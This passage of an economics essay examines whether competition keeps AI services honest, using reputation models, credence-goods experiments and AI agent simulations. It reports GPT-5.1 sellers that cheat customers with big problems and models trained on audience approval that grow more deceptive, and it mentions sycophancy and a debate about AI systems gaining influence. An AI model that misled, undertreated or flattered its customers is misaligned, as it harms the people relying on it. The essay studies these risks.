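If the seller stays honest, its future business is worth dm + d²m + d³m and so on, which adds up to dm/(1 − d). Cheating for one month earns it an extra s and puts that future business at risk with probability q. Honesty therefore pays only if

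s ≤ q × dm/(1 − d),

or, solving for the margin,

m ≥ s(1 − d)/(dq).

The same condition applies to a seller that plans to cheat every month rather than once. A deployer makes the same comparison when it weighs a $3 commission against the chance of losing a customer, except that the customer's value now depends on how much the deployer earns from honest work. The reputation premium is the profit on honest sales that makes honesty more profitable than cheating.

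*Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro, 1980) derives the same relation using an interest rate r = (1 − d)/d, which makes the premium rs/q. Here s is the difference in cost between the quality the seller promises and the lowest quality it could get away with selling. The published version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (Shapiro, 1983), argues that, in general, high-quality goods must sell for more than they cost to produce, or their sellers would cut quality before buyers noticed.

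The next table shows the smallest margin that keeps a seller honest when cheating would save it $1 a month. In the middle column, d is 0.99, which corresponds to an interest rate of about 13% a year. The last column adds a 5% chance each month that the seller loses the business even if it is honest, for example because a rival releases a better model. That lowers d to about 0.94.

| Chance per month that customers find out | Margin needed, d = 0.99 | Margin needed, d ≈ 0.94 |
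|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.02 | $0.13 |
| 1% | $1.01 | $6.33 |
| 0.1% | $10.10 | $63.30 |

When customers are good at noticing cheating, a margin of two cents for every dollar the seller could save by cheating is enough to keep it honest, so almost any profitable business will be. If they notice only once in a thousand months, the seller must earn ten times what it could save. Customers of AI services can easily be this slow to notice, because bad work often succeeds by chance and some of its harm takes years to appear.

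The last column also suggests that frequent switching by customers can weaken sellers' incentive to be honest, even though it seems to discipline them. If customers switch mainly to try the newest model, an honest seller loses them almost as fast as a dishonest one. It then has less future business to protect and needs about six times the margin to stay honest.

Delay has a similar effect. Suppose customers always discover the cheating, but only after n months. The seller then cheats for n months before it loses anything, and the condition becomes

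m ≥ s(1/dⁿ − 1).

With d at 0.99, a seller whose cheating is discovered after one month needs a margin of 1 cent for every dollar that cheating saves. A web developer whose careless security is discovered after two years needs 27 cents, which is still modest. Delay alone therefore weakens reputation as a deterrent less than a low chance of discovery does, at least for a seller that expects to be in business in two years.

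These figures assume that a seller loses all its customers at once when one of them catches it. If only the customer who noticed leaves, the margin needed to keep the seller honest depends on how often she buys. With an interest rate of 10% a year and a 5% chance that she notices any given lapse, a firm that buys something every week would have to pay a margin of about 4 cents for each dollar the seller could save by a lapse. Someone who buys one tax return a year would have to pay $2 per dollar saved.

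The premium needed to keep a seller honest can also exceed what honesty is worth to the customer. In the market with four sellers, suppose that the relationship has no fixed end, but that a customer whose big problem was left unsolved finds out only with probability q. She can buy the cheap service for 3 and gain 2 on average, so she will pay at most 8 for a reliable one. A reliable service costs the seller 4 on average, which leaves room for a margin of 4. The seller saves 4 whenever it gives the cheap service to someone with a big problem, so it needs a margin of at least 0.0404/q to stay honest. If she always finds out, that is about 0.04, and reputation solves the problem at almost no extra cost. If she finds out 1% of the time, it is 4.04, so no price she would accept keeps the seller honest.

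### When a rival undercuts

Price competition tends to remove the profit margin that keeps sellers honest. Suppose an honest service costs $10 a month to provide, a careless one costs $9, and customers detect carelessness 1% of the time. The price must be at least $11.01 for honesty to pay. A rival then offers what looks like the same service for $10.50. At that price it gains more by cheating than by protecting its reputation, so it provides the careless service and earns $1.50 a month. Customers who see two similar products choose the cheaper one. The first seller must either lose them or match the price, at which point it also gains more by cheating.

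Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, examined this conflict in a market where any customer who receives poor quality tells all the others at once, at no cost, and they never forget. Every firm still cheats at the competitive price, because that price just covers the cost of honest sales and the firm loses no profit when its customers leave. Good communication between customers therefore deters cheating only if honest sales earn a profit that the firm would lose. Klein and Leffler trace this idea to Adam Smith, who observed in 1776 that goldsmiths earned more than other workers of equal skill because people had to trust them with precious metals.

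Klein and Leffler conclude that the market can still keep the service good. If customers understand the problem, they will refuse to buy at $10.50, because they know that nobody could profitably be honest at that price, so the price stays at $11.01. The extra profit attracts new sellers, who can't win customers by charging less. Klein and Leffler expect them to compete by spending money on things that lose their value if the firm loses its reputation, such as a famous logo, an expensive sign or an advertising campaign. This spending uses up the profits, but it also serves as collateral, which the seller forfeits if it cheats.

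An AI company could post collateral of this kind without intending to. Klein and Leffler note that equipment also serves as collateral if the firm couldn't recover its cost after losing its customers. A company that has spent heavily to train a model and build a brand has much to lose from a scandal. It has less to lose if it could sell the same model under another name or rent out its computers. An anonymous reseller that rents access to other companies' models has almost nothing to lose.

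Customers have difficulty knowing which price is too low. In the example, they would need to know what an honest service costs, how much a careless one saves, and how often careless sellers get caught. Klein and Leffler acknowledge that customers are generally unsure about costs, and that a high price may reflect inefficiency instead of a healthy premium. A low price for an AI service is also ambiguous. If one provider charges half as much as another for what is advertised as the same model, it may be running the model more efficiently or serving a cheaper one. A customer who took every low price as a sign of cheating would reject real improvements.

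Prices therefore don't have to fall until every seller cheats. They can stay high enough to support honest selling where customers distrust bargains or pay more for a name they know. But a company can't count on customers to recognise the difference between $11.01 and $10.50. *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (Shapiro, 1982) also showed that reputation works imperfectly, because it rewards good quality only after a lag.

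### Good sellers leave

The sellers discussed so far could all have done good work if it had been profitable. In other markets, some sellers can do better work than others, and Akerlof's theory of adverse selection explains why the better ones may leave.

Suppose three companies sell AI tax assistants that customers can't tell apart. Each assistant is worth 20% more to a customer than it costs to provide.

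| Assistant | Cost per return | Value to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Best | $30 | $36 |
| Middling | $20 | $24 |
| Worst | $10 | $12 |

A customer who picks at random gets $24 of value on average, so she won't pay more than $24. At that price, the company with the best assistant would lose $6 on every return, so it leaves. Customers notice that the average has fallen to $18 and won't pay more than that, so the company with the second-best assistant leaves too, and only the worst assistant remains. Customers would have paid $33 for the best assistant if they could have recognised it, and both sides would have gained.

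None of the companies behaved dishonestly, and competition made the outcome worse only by leaving the good companies no profits elsewhere to cover their losses. But the result depends on the numbers. If each assistant were worth 50% more than its cost, customers would pay $30 on average, and all three companies could stay. The result also requires sellers to know how good their products are but be unable to prove it to customers. A free trial might prove the quality of a translation into the customer's own language, but it would prove little about a tax return that nobody audits for years.

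For AI services, the most important costs may be those a company pays before it has any customers. Once a company has trained a careful model, each additional answer can be cheap to produce, so the company may keep selling answers at a price that would never repay the cost of training. But if it can't charge more for careful work, it has no commercial reason to pay for that work again when it trains its next model. Economists disagree about how well the lemons theory describes even the used-car market, so applying it to AI services requires evidence.

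### Charges that no rival exposes

A rival can attack a dishonest seller by exposing it to its customers. An AI company that bills fairly, for example, could advertise that its competitors pad their answers. Carl Shapiro made this argument in 1995 about companies that sell equipment cheaply and then overcharge for supplies and repairs. He reasoned that a competitor could win their customers by advertising a lower total cost.

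Gabaix and Laibson (2006), in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, explain why a competitor may not try to remove the problem. In their example, a hotel room costs $100 to provide. Guests who don't think ahead spend another $20 on parking, telephone calls and room service, which cost the hotel nothing. Competition therefore pushes the advertised room price down to $80.

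Now an honest hotel opens. It charges $100 with no extras and advertises the truth about its rivals. Guests who see the advertisement learn that they can book the $80 room and avoid the extras, for instance by taking a taxi instead of renting a car that needs parking. If this inconvenience costs them $10, the $80 room costs them $90 in all, which is still less than $100, so they book it. The honest hotel gains no guests and therefore has no reason to advertise, even if advertising is free.

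The argument works only if enough customers are unaware of the extra charge, because their spending pays for the low advertised price. Gabaix and Laibson show that hotels can go on hiding the charge if the share of unaware customers is greater than

e/p̄,

where e is the cost of avoiding the extras and p̄ is the most that a hotel can charge for them. In the example this is 10/20, or one half. If three quarters of guests are unaware, competition brings the room price to $85, so an informed guest pays $95 including the inconvenience and stays with the first hotel. If only 40% are unaware, the room costs $92 and an informed guest would pay $102. She would then prefer the honest hotel, and telling the truth becomes good business.

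Customers also learn from experience. In an extended version of the model, they buy the extras several times before they notice the hidden charges. If every customer faces ten such purchases and the unaware ones notice after eight, the share of unaware customers needed to guarantee that hidden charges last rises from 50% to 62.5%. If they notice after five, it rises to 100%, and the model no longer guarantees that hidden charges will last. Gabaix and Laibson expect particular hidden charges to fade as customers learn about them, and companies to invent new ones. They cite a survey in which only 3% of printer owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought the printer.

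Some charges for AI services fit this pattern. A provider might advertise a low price per token and earn its profit from needlessly long answers. A customer who learned of this could ask for short answers and keep the low price, so a rival that exposed the padding might win few customers. Hidden reasoning is different, because a customer may have no practical way to reduce it. In the hotel example, if the $20 charge on an $80 room were unavoidable, guests would pay $100, the same as at the honest hotel. The honest hotel would again gain nothing by exposing the charge, but customers would lose nothing from it, because competition has already lowered the room price by $20.

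That defence of competition is fair when the hidden item is a price that every customer pays, but weaker when it is the quality of the work. A provider that secretly uses a cheaper model may pass all its savings on to the customer, as the sellers who charge 3 for the cheap service do, and still leave her with a wrong answer that costs her far more than she saved. Padding also uses computing time, unlike the free extras in the example, so somebody has to pay for the waste.

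### Competing for talented staff

Sellers compete for employees as well as customers, and this can also harm work that nobody measures. Bénabou and Tirole (2015), in *Bonus Culture*, combine the problem of the teacher whose pay depends on test scores with a contest between employers for talent. Each employee divides effort between unmeasured work a, such as careful long-term planning, and measured work b, such as sales. The employee's satisfaction is

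va + (θ + b)y + z − C(a, b),

where v is the pleasure taken in doing the unmeasured work well, θ is talent, y is the bonus for each unit of measured output, z is a fixed salary and C is the cost of effort. Talent adds to measured output without any extra effort, and employers can't see it directly.

An employer that wants talented staff can raise the bonus and cut the fixed salary. Talented people like this offer because they produce more and so earn more in bonuses, while everyone else prefers the safer salary. But rivals can make the same offer, so the bonus for talented employees rises above the level best for the employer and the employee together.

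For example, suppose each unit of either kind of work is worth 10 to the employer, v is 5.5, the cost of effort is a²/2 + b²/2 + ab/2, and talented employees produce 3 more units than the others. The best bonus is then 5 per unit, and with that bonus an employee does 4 units of unmeasured work and 3 of measured work. Competition raises the bonus for talented employees to 8. They then do 2 units of unmeasured work and 7 of measured work, and the combined benefit to employer and employee falls by 6.

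An employer with no rivals makes the opposite mistake. It gives less talented employees too small a bonus, because this lets it pay the talented ones less. If 40% of employees are talented, the average waste per employee in this example is 0.9 with a single employer and 2.4 with full competition. More generally, Bénabou and Tirole find that a moderate amount of competition for staff is best, and that full competition would be efficient if measured output were all that mattered.

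Their main examples come from banking, but an AI company could have the same problem if it attracted its best engineers with bonuses for benchmark scores, user growth or early releases. Those engineers would then give security and candid advice less attention than customers would want. The economic model can't establish how far AI companies actually reward staff this way.

### Do competing AI agents earn agency rents?

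The reputation premium is a form of agency rent, since a seller earns it only because customers can't watch what it does. Researchers have disagreed about whether competition between AI agents would remove such rents. The question arose in 2019, when the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a future in which AI systems with aims of their own slowly gain influence at people's expense. The economist Robin Hanson objected that this seemed to require much larger agency rents than economists find among human agents, and that anyone who expects AI to be so different should explain why. Christiano replied that rents of an ordinary size would be enough if AI systems could accumulate them.

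The gold mine illustrates the argument that competition removes rents. The $100 bonus leaves a hard-working miner with a rent of about $34. If many miners want the job, they will bid against each other to pay the owner for it until the price reaches about $34. The winner still works hard, because the bonus is unchanged, but his rent has gone to the owner. Competition should work even faster between AI agents, because a company can copy software in moments, whereas training another skilled worker takes years.

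This works only if the miner can pay. A miner with no savings can't offer $34, so he can only offer to accept a smaller bonus. With a bonus of $90, hard work raises his expected pay by only $30, which is less than the $33 the effort costs him, so he would idle. An owner who understands this will turn the offer down, just as a wary customer refuses a suspiciously cheap service. The rent therefore remains however many miners apply.

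AI companies are usually richer than miners, so they can pay for a customer's business in advance, for instance with several free months. This supports the view that competition will remove the rents. But the bonus in the mine works because the owner can see the gold. A customer who can't judge a tax return has no result to tie a bonus to, so she relies on the seller wanting to keep her as a customer. If sellers compete until honest sales earn no profit, they no longer have that reason to be honest.

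Shapiro's analysis helps to reconcile the two positions by separating a seller's lifetime profit from its margin on each sale. A seller that could save $1 a month by cheating, with a 1% chance of discovery, needs a continuing margin of about $1.01 a month, and its future margins are together worth about $100. New sellers will therefore spend up to $100 on free service or advertising to build a reputation. Such a seller makes no excess profit over its life, as the first side predicts, but it must keep earning a rent every month, as the second side insists.

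Some features of AI could increase the rents instead. Harder tasks and weaker monitoring both tend to raise them, and people may struggle to supervise software that is more capable than they are. Economists have rarely modelled a principal who understands less than the agent in this way, and their results are often sensitive to small changes in assumptions, so they can't use existing theory to estimate how large the rents would be. Copies of one model also compete less than the same number of different models would, because a customer gains nothing by replacing a copy that cuts corners with another that cuts the same ones.

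Even if competition removed every rent, customers could still get bad work. In the market with four sellers, a price of 2 would leave the sellers with no profit, and every customer with a big problem would still pay for a service that didn't solve it.

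## What happens in experiments and in existing markets for expert services?

Economic theory does not settle how competition affects expert services. In a review of research on credence goods, Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) describe assumptions under which prices alone keep sellers honest, but fraud can occur if any of them fails. Researchers have therefore studied how sellers behave in laboratory markets, in trades such as car repair, and more recently in simulated markets where AI agents buy and sell.

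### People in a laboratory market

In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) had 936 students trade for real money in markets of four sellers and four customers. Each student kept the same role for 16 rounds. After every round, customers learned what they had earned, so they could work out whether the service had solved their problem. The costs and values were the same as in the earlier example, except that sellers earned 1.6 in any round when they served nobody.

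The researchers switched four features on or off, which gave 16 versions of the market. The features were the liability rule, the verifiability rule, reputation and competition. With reputation on, customers could recognise a seller they had dealt with before. With competition on, they could compare all four sellers' prices and choose one, instead of meeting a seller at random.

Liability made the largest difference. In groups without competition or reputation, customers bought about half the time when sellers were free to undertreat them, and more than 80% of the time when liability required sellers to solve the problem. Liability also raised the groups' share of the possible gains from trade from below 20% to above 80%.

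Verifiability had no significant effect in these groups, although in theory it should have worked just as well. Sellers undertreated 53% of customers with big problems when there were no rules, and 60% under verifiability. Very few sellers charged the equal margins that the theory predicts. Most chose prices that made the cheap service more profitable.

The students were still more honest than the theory predicts. With no rules, 13 of 48 sellers gave every customer the cheap service and charged the higher price, but 27% always provided the service the customer needed, although cheating would have earned them more. Their honesty may help explain why trade continued when the theory predicts that nobody would buy anything.

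*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* lists the results for the students who competed for customers without being liable:

| Features added to competition | Customers who bought | Average price paid | Undertreatment | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 5.35 | 73% | 13% |
| Reputation | 85% | 5.80 | 64% | 14% |
| Verifiability | 88% | 5.19 | 53% | 34% |
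| Both | 93% | 5.58 | 36% | 46% |

Competition brought in more customers but did not improve the work. With no rules, the undertreatment rate was 73% when sellers competed and 53% when they didn't. Low prices may be part of the reason. The thorough service cost a seller 6, so a seller charging the average price of 5.35 lost money by providing it.

Reputation alone had little effect, perhaps because customers knew only their own history with each seller. Verifiability seems to have had a larger effect when sellers competed, although Dulleck and colleagues conclude that its effect was minor at best across the whole experiment. Competition worked best when customers could both recognise a seller and see which service they had received. Even then, sellers undertreated more than a third of customers with big problems, and the groups lost more than half of the possible gains.

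The sums of money in the experiment were small. Four points were worth one euro, so a customer who paid 5.35 points for a service that failed lost about €1.34. Professional sellers can gain much more by cheating, but they also risk lawsuits, public criticism and the loss of their licences. The experiment is therefore better evidence about which rules help than about how often real experts cheat.

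### Experts who mislead their own clients

Some of the best field evidence comes from comparing how experts treat their clients with how they treat themselves. *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed* (Levitt and Syverson, 2008) compares homes that American estate agents sold for clients with the agents' own homes. The agents' own homes sold for 3.7% more and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer, after adjusting for recorded differences between the houses. The clients seem to have sold too cheaply and too soon.

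An estate agent's commission rises with the sale price, but the agent gains much less from a higher price than the client does. Suppose the agent personally keeps 1.5% of the price. On a $300,000 house, waiting for an extra 3.7% would earn the client about $11,100 before commission and the agent about $167. The agent may reasonably think this isn't worth another nine days of showing the house. An agent who owns the house keeps nearly all of the extra money, and so has a much better reason to wait.

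Agents might also keep their own homes in better condition or be more patient than other sellers, which the records may not capture. The 3.7% could therefore overstate the harm from bad advice. However, the longer wait is consistent with agents hurrying their clients.

A Swiss study that Dulleck and colleagues cite found that ordinary people were a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than doctors and their families were. This suggests that surgeons overtreat patients who know less, although doctors may also be healthier or more reluctant to have surgery. In Japan, where doctors often sell the drugs they prescribe, Toshiaki Iizuka found that profit margins influenced what doctors prescribed, even after he allowed for patients' health.

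Car repair is the standard example of a credence good, and Henry Schneider studied it in a 2012 field experiment. Undercover researchers took a test car to garages, posing sometimes as one-time customers and sometimes as potential regulars. Schneider found widespread undertreatment and overtreatment, as Xu, Lim and colleagues (2025) note in *Doing Less for More*. The prospect of repeat business did not significantly improve the results. Some of the mechanics may have been incompetent rather than dishonest.

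The prospect of repeat business may not keep a garage honest, because bad work can bring a customer back. In the model of Xu and colleagues, a dishonest mechanic sells a cheap repair for a serious fault. When the repair fails, the customer goes back if that takes less effort than finding another garage, and the mechanic sells her the expensive repair as well. The same could happen with an AI service that charges for each attempt. A customer whose AI-written program doesn't work may pay the same service again to fix it, because it already has the code and the conversation history.

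The model also suggests that customers are not always better off when more sellers are honest. Customers who expect honesty accept recommendations more readily, which makes it easier for the remaining dishonest sellers to cheat them. The researchers did not test this theoretical result on real garages.

Some evidence favours competition. Rasch and Waibel used data from a motorists' association's nationwide check of German garages and found that more intense competition reduced a garage's incentive to overcharge. Garages in financial trouble, or with little concern for their reputation, had a stronger incentive to do so. This is consistent with the laboratory results, in which competition lowered prices but did not stop undertreatment. Overcharging affects the bill, which customers can compare more easily than the quality of a repair.

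### Experts whose clients want leniency

In some markets, customers want a favorable result from the expert even if it is wrong. Governments require vehicle emissions tests to protect the public from air pollution, but motorists pay for the tests and usually want to pass. A garage can therefore please a customer by deceiving the public about a dirty car's emissions.

Hubbard (2001), in *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, studied vehicle emissions tests in California. Motorists were 30% more likely to return to a firm that had passed them than to one that had failed them, and they also avoided firms that failed many other customers. Customers can therefore reward and punish experts effectively when they can see the result they care about.

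A garage that also repairs cars can profit by failing a clean car and selling its owner an unnecessary repair. The fear of losing customers discourages this, but it also encourages the garage to pass a dirty car. Victor Bennett and colleagues found in 2013 that testing stations with more local competitors were more lenient, so competition seems to have given motorists more of what they wanted while harming the public.

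Credit ratings have a similar conflict of interest. Companies that sell bonds usually pay the agencies that rate them, while investors rely on the ratings to judge whether they will be repaid. In a 2011 paper, Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that ratings from Moody's and Standard & Poor's rose and became worse at predicting defaults as Fitch grew into a serious rival, misleading investors. Other changes in the bond market during those years may have contributed, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a third competitor would make ratings more accurate.

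An AI service that inspected a company's accounts or checked its products for safety could come under the same pressure. The company would choose and pay for the service, and could replace a strict one with a lenient one. Giving the company better information would not help, because it already knows what it is buying.

### AI agents as buyers and sellers

Erlei and Meub repeated the laboratory market with GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from November 2025, in place of the students. Copies of the model played all four sellers and all four customers. The researchers gave some sellers no objective and told others to maximise their own payoff, care only about fairness between themselves and the customer, or maximise the combined payoff. The instructions used neutral names such as "Player A" and did not mention fraud.

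The researchers first ran 600 single-round markets, 50 for each combination of objective and rule. With no rules, both the self-interested sellers and those without an objective (the default sellers) always planned to provide the cheap service and charge the higher price, and customers stayed away. Sellers who aimed to maximise the combined payoff attracted nearly all customers but charged so little that they lost money.

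Under verifiability, customers' choices seem to have depended more on low prices than on sellers' incentives. On average, default sellers charged about 4 for the cheap service and 7 for the thorough one. Since the services cost 2 and 6, these sellers earned more from the cheap one. A customer who understood this would have expected to gain only 1 from buying, compared with 1.6 from staying out, yet every customer bought. Self-interested sellers charged about 5 and 9, which gave them equal margins and, in theory, no reason to cheat. Nobody bought from them. The customers' suspicion was justified, because most of these sellers planned to cheat anyway.

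Liability brought every customer into the market. It had also increased trade among the students, but some customers still stayed out in the groups without competition or reputation. In theory, competition should push the price down to 5, but the default and self-interested sellers charged 8. With only one round, they had no chance to see that a rival had undercut them.

Erlei and Meub then ran 16-round markets, 15 for each combination, and left out liability because it had already solved the problem. Prices fell over the first few rounds, and most customers started buying. But the default and self-interested sellers kept undertreating almost everyone with a big problem, and customers still returned as long as the price was low. With self-interested sellers whom customers could not recognise, each group earned about 15 a round, compared with 24 if every seller had been honest.

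Reputation, which let customers recognise sellers, had no consistent effect. With self-interested sellers, it lowered a group's income from about 15 to about 10 a round. The four customers together earned 55 over the whole game, compared with the 102 they would have earned by never buying anything. With default sellers, reputation raised a group's income from about 15 to about 20 a round and slightly reduced undertreatment.

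These income figures need caution, because some of the apparent benefit or harm from reputation may reflect which problems the customers happened to have. If all four customers get the cheap service and half of their problems are big, a group should earn about 12 a round. Even at the 87% rate of undertreatment found among default sellers with reputation, it should earn less than 14. The sellers' conduct alone therefore can't explain incomes of 15 and 20. The most likely explanation is that fewer than half of the problems were big in some of the markets. The regressions support this. For default sellers, the analysis of undertreatment, which covers only big problems, includes 1,464 of 1,920 observations, when even odds would give about 1,800.

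The rates of undertreatment are more informative, because they count only customers with big problems. This table compares the AI sellers with the students when sellers competed without either rule:

| Sellers | Customers can recognise them | Average price paid | Undertreatment | Customer earns per round | Seller earns per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | No | 5.35 | 73% | 1.21 | 2.36 |
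| Students | Yes | 5.80 | 64% | 0.94 | 2.65 |
| Default AI | No | 4.66 | almost 100% | 1.61 | 2.04 |
| Default AI | Yes | 4.63 | 87% | 2.87 | 2.17 |
| Self-interested AI | No | 3.95 | 100% | 2.50 | 1.31 |
| Self-interested AI | Yes | 4.11 | 100% | 0.87 | 1.57 |
| AI told to be fair | No | 4.37 | 2% | 5.55 | −0.01 |
| AI told to be fair | Yes | 5.32 | 5% | 4.42 | 0.93 |

A short instruction to be fair reduced undertreatment from nearly 100% to 2%, a much larger change than reputation produced. The students fell between these extremes, since some were honest and others weren't. The AI customers also mostly chose the cheapest seller. A default seller with any customers had about three of the four customers, while a student seller had one or two.

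However, sellers told to be fair earned nothing on average when customers could not recognise them, and less than self-interested sellers when customers could. A company that chose its model's instructions purely for profit would have had no reason to tell it to be fair. Under verifiability, by contrast, the fair sellers earned more than the self-interested ones, because customers paid them about twice as much. A rule that lets customers see what they received may therefore make fairness more profitable, even though verifiability did not make self-interested sellers honest.

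Erlei and Meub also conclude that AI markets are generally more efficient than human ones, but their comparison exaggerates the difference. They calculate that, without reputation, the market with default AI sellers achieved 47% of the possible gains, compared with 13% for the students. But a customer and a seller together earned almost the same in both markets, 3.65 with AI and 3.57 with students. Students in both roles received 1.6 for not trading, while AI sellers received nothing, so almost the same income counts as a much larger gain for the AI agents.

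Another simulation examined whether price competition discourages AI agents from improving their skills. In *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026) built a market like the websites where freelancers bid for work. In each round, an agent could either bid for jobs or give up that income to train. When the researchers revealed the previous round's winning prices, the agents undercut each other and trained less than when bids stayed secret.

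The result is consistent with the concern that price competition can reduce spending on quality. But in the main experiments the agents did not do any jobs. One formula turned each agent's skill into a quality score, and another chose the winners based on their prices and reputations. The simulation shows how AI agents bid under these rules, but customers may choose between AI services differently.

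### Models trained to win customers

The GPT-5.1 sellers responded to incentives the researchers described to them. Competition could also affect a model earlier, if its developer trains it on whatever customers choose. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories.

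For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o mini, another OpenAI model, then played 20 people who each said which message they preferred and why. In one method, the researchers trained the model to write more like the winning message. In the other, they also trained it to predict what the 20 simulated people would think of the messages. They then compared the trained models with the originals on new examples and used GPT-4o to look for false or harmful content.

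The next table shows the results of the second method. An untrained model would win 50% of comparisons against itself.

| Task and type of harm | Model | Wins against the untrained model | Harmful messages before training | Harmful messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
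| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections: disinformation | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media: disinformation | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Harm increased in five of these six cases, although the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. In one example, the original model advertised a watch case without mentioning its material, while the trained model described it as silicone, a detail that was not in the product description. Training also increased populist language in campaign statements and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in social media posts. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which became more popular and more accurate.

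The paper's best-known figures make the sales result look stronger than it is. The abstract reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but they come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3% increased misrepresentation by only 5.7%. The 14% rise is also small in absolute terms, at about three more misleading pitches per thousand. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times and twice found the same rate of misrepresentation before and after training, so the whole increase comes from the other check.

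Misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose by 57% with the first training method, from 0.9% to 1.4%, but the model won practically no more customers than before. If deception did not help it to sell, success in the market cannot explain why deception increased. Further training may itself have made the model less careful. Comparing the model with others trained on randomly chosen messages, instead of winning ones, would help to separate the two explanations.

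El and Zou repeated the experiments with simulated people described by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of by a short biography. The trained models again won more often. Misrepresentation in sales rose by 18% on average and populism by 19%, so these results held up fairly well. But disinformation in election campaigns did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by about 6%. Social media disinformation rose by only 9%, compared with 71% in the original experiments.

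The researchers also showed real people pairs of product descriptions by the original and trained Llama models and asked which would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. This confirms that training on simulated customers can make a model more persuasive to humans. But nobody bought anything, and the test did not establish whether people preferred the misleading descriptions or the better-written ones.

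The experiment is also less about competition than its framing suggests. The training rewarded a model for pleasing its audience, and a company with no rivals could train a model the same way to sell more. Competition would make the problem worse if it pushed companies to use such training or to release a model before checking it, but the experiment did not include companies making those decisions.

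### From simulations to real AI services

OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 is some evidence that training on customers' approval can do harm in real products, as well as in small models with simulated customers. But OpenAI reversed the update after users complained, which suggests that companies respond when the harm is obvious enough.

The size of the effects in *Moloch's Bargain* is harder to generalize to commercial models. A company selling a model would normally add safety training and check the results, which could remove much of the deception. But a more capable model might learn to mislead customers in ways GPT-4o would not detect. Experiments on two 8-billion-parameter models can't show which effect would be larger.

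Erlei and Meub's simulated sellers also differ from a real AI service in that each decided for itself whether to cheat, whereas in a real service the company chooses the model and writes its instructions. The strong effect of instructions is probably the most useful result for real services, and it fits the flight-booking experiments, in which a sentence in the system prompt led many models to favour a sponsor. Because instructions have such a strong effect, the high rate of cheating by default sellers is weak evidence of how often companies will cheat. The researchers had asked the model to act as a participant in a game and find a strategy, which is a very different task from preparing a tax return.

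The simulated customers had some advantages over real ones. They knew what each service cost the seller and how likely a big problem was, and they learned immediately how much they had earned. Even so, they kept buying from sellers who cheated them. Human customers might be less patient, and they can read reviews, demand refunds or complain to a regulator, none of which the simulation allowed.

If people let AI agents do their shopping, however, simulated customers become a better guide to real markets. El and Zou make this point about sales pitches, which may soon have to persuade a customer's software instead of the customer. An AI agent that looks mainly at the price, as GPT-5.1 did, would reward sellers for cutting corners. A company might reduce this problem by giving its shopping agent better instructions or access to sellers' records, and newer models may reason better about sellers'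 incentives.

The simulations probably also understate the variety among real sellers. More than a quarter of the students who sold without rules or competition were always honest, so a customer who changed sellers had some chance of finding one of them. In each simulated market, all four sellers were copies of one model with the same objective, and a customer who left one cheat usually met another. Real AI companies use different models and instructions, so customers gain more from switching if they can tell which services are honest.

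## When does competition help?

A customer who can't tell which AI service is honest may still gain from consulting several, if they would mislead her in different directions. This is the strongest argument for competition, because it doesn't require any single provider to share her interests. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that, under certain conditions, she can do nearly as well with several biased models as with one perfectly aligned with her interests.

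### A doctor and rival drug makers

In one example, a doctor asks medical AI models what to prescribe. Drug companies own or sponsor the models. Each model's objective favors better treatment, other things being equal, but also favors its sponsor's drugs.

Suppose there are two companies, A and B, with one drug each. The right drug is worth 10 to a patient and the wrong one 7. Each company values the patient's benefit as much as the doctor does, but gains another 6 from selling its own drug. For a patient who needs drug A, the two choices are worth:

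| Drug prescribed | To the patient | To company A | To company B | Average of the companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 16 | 10 | 13 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 13 | 10 |

Company B would like the doctor to prescribe the wrong drug. But every prescription earns the extra 6 for exactly one company, so the companies' average is always 3 more than the patient's benefit. The average therefore ranks the drugs as the doctor would.

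Now suppose that half of all patients need each drug, the doctor can't tell which drug a patient needs, and neither model reveals it. She prescribes B to everyone. Patients get 8.5 on average, company A also gets 8.5, and company B gets 14.5. If company A's model revealed which drug each patient needs, every patient would get 10, and each company would make half the sales and get 13. Company A would gain 4.5 and company B would lose 1.5, so company A has a reason to have its model disclose the information.

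The proof depends on the companies' average gain being the same as the patients' gain, 1.5. Whenever the doctor is doing worse than she would with a perfectly aligned model, switching to that model's behaviour would raise the companies' average payoff, so at least one company would gain by switching. In a Nash equilibrium, where no company can gain by changing its model, the doctor must therefore already be doing as well as she can.

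In general, let u(a, y) be the value to the customer of taking action a in situation y, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be its value to provider i. The theorem requires weights wᵢ that are not negative and add up to 1, and a constant c, such that

|Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and situation. In other words, some weighted mixture of the providers' interests has to come within ε of the customer's. In the example, the weights are one half each, c is −3 and ε is zero. The customer is then sure to lose no more than 2ε compared with using a perfectly aligned model. She doesn't need to know the weights, which appear only in the proof.

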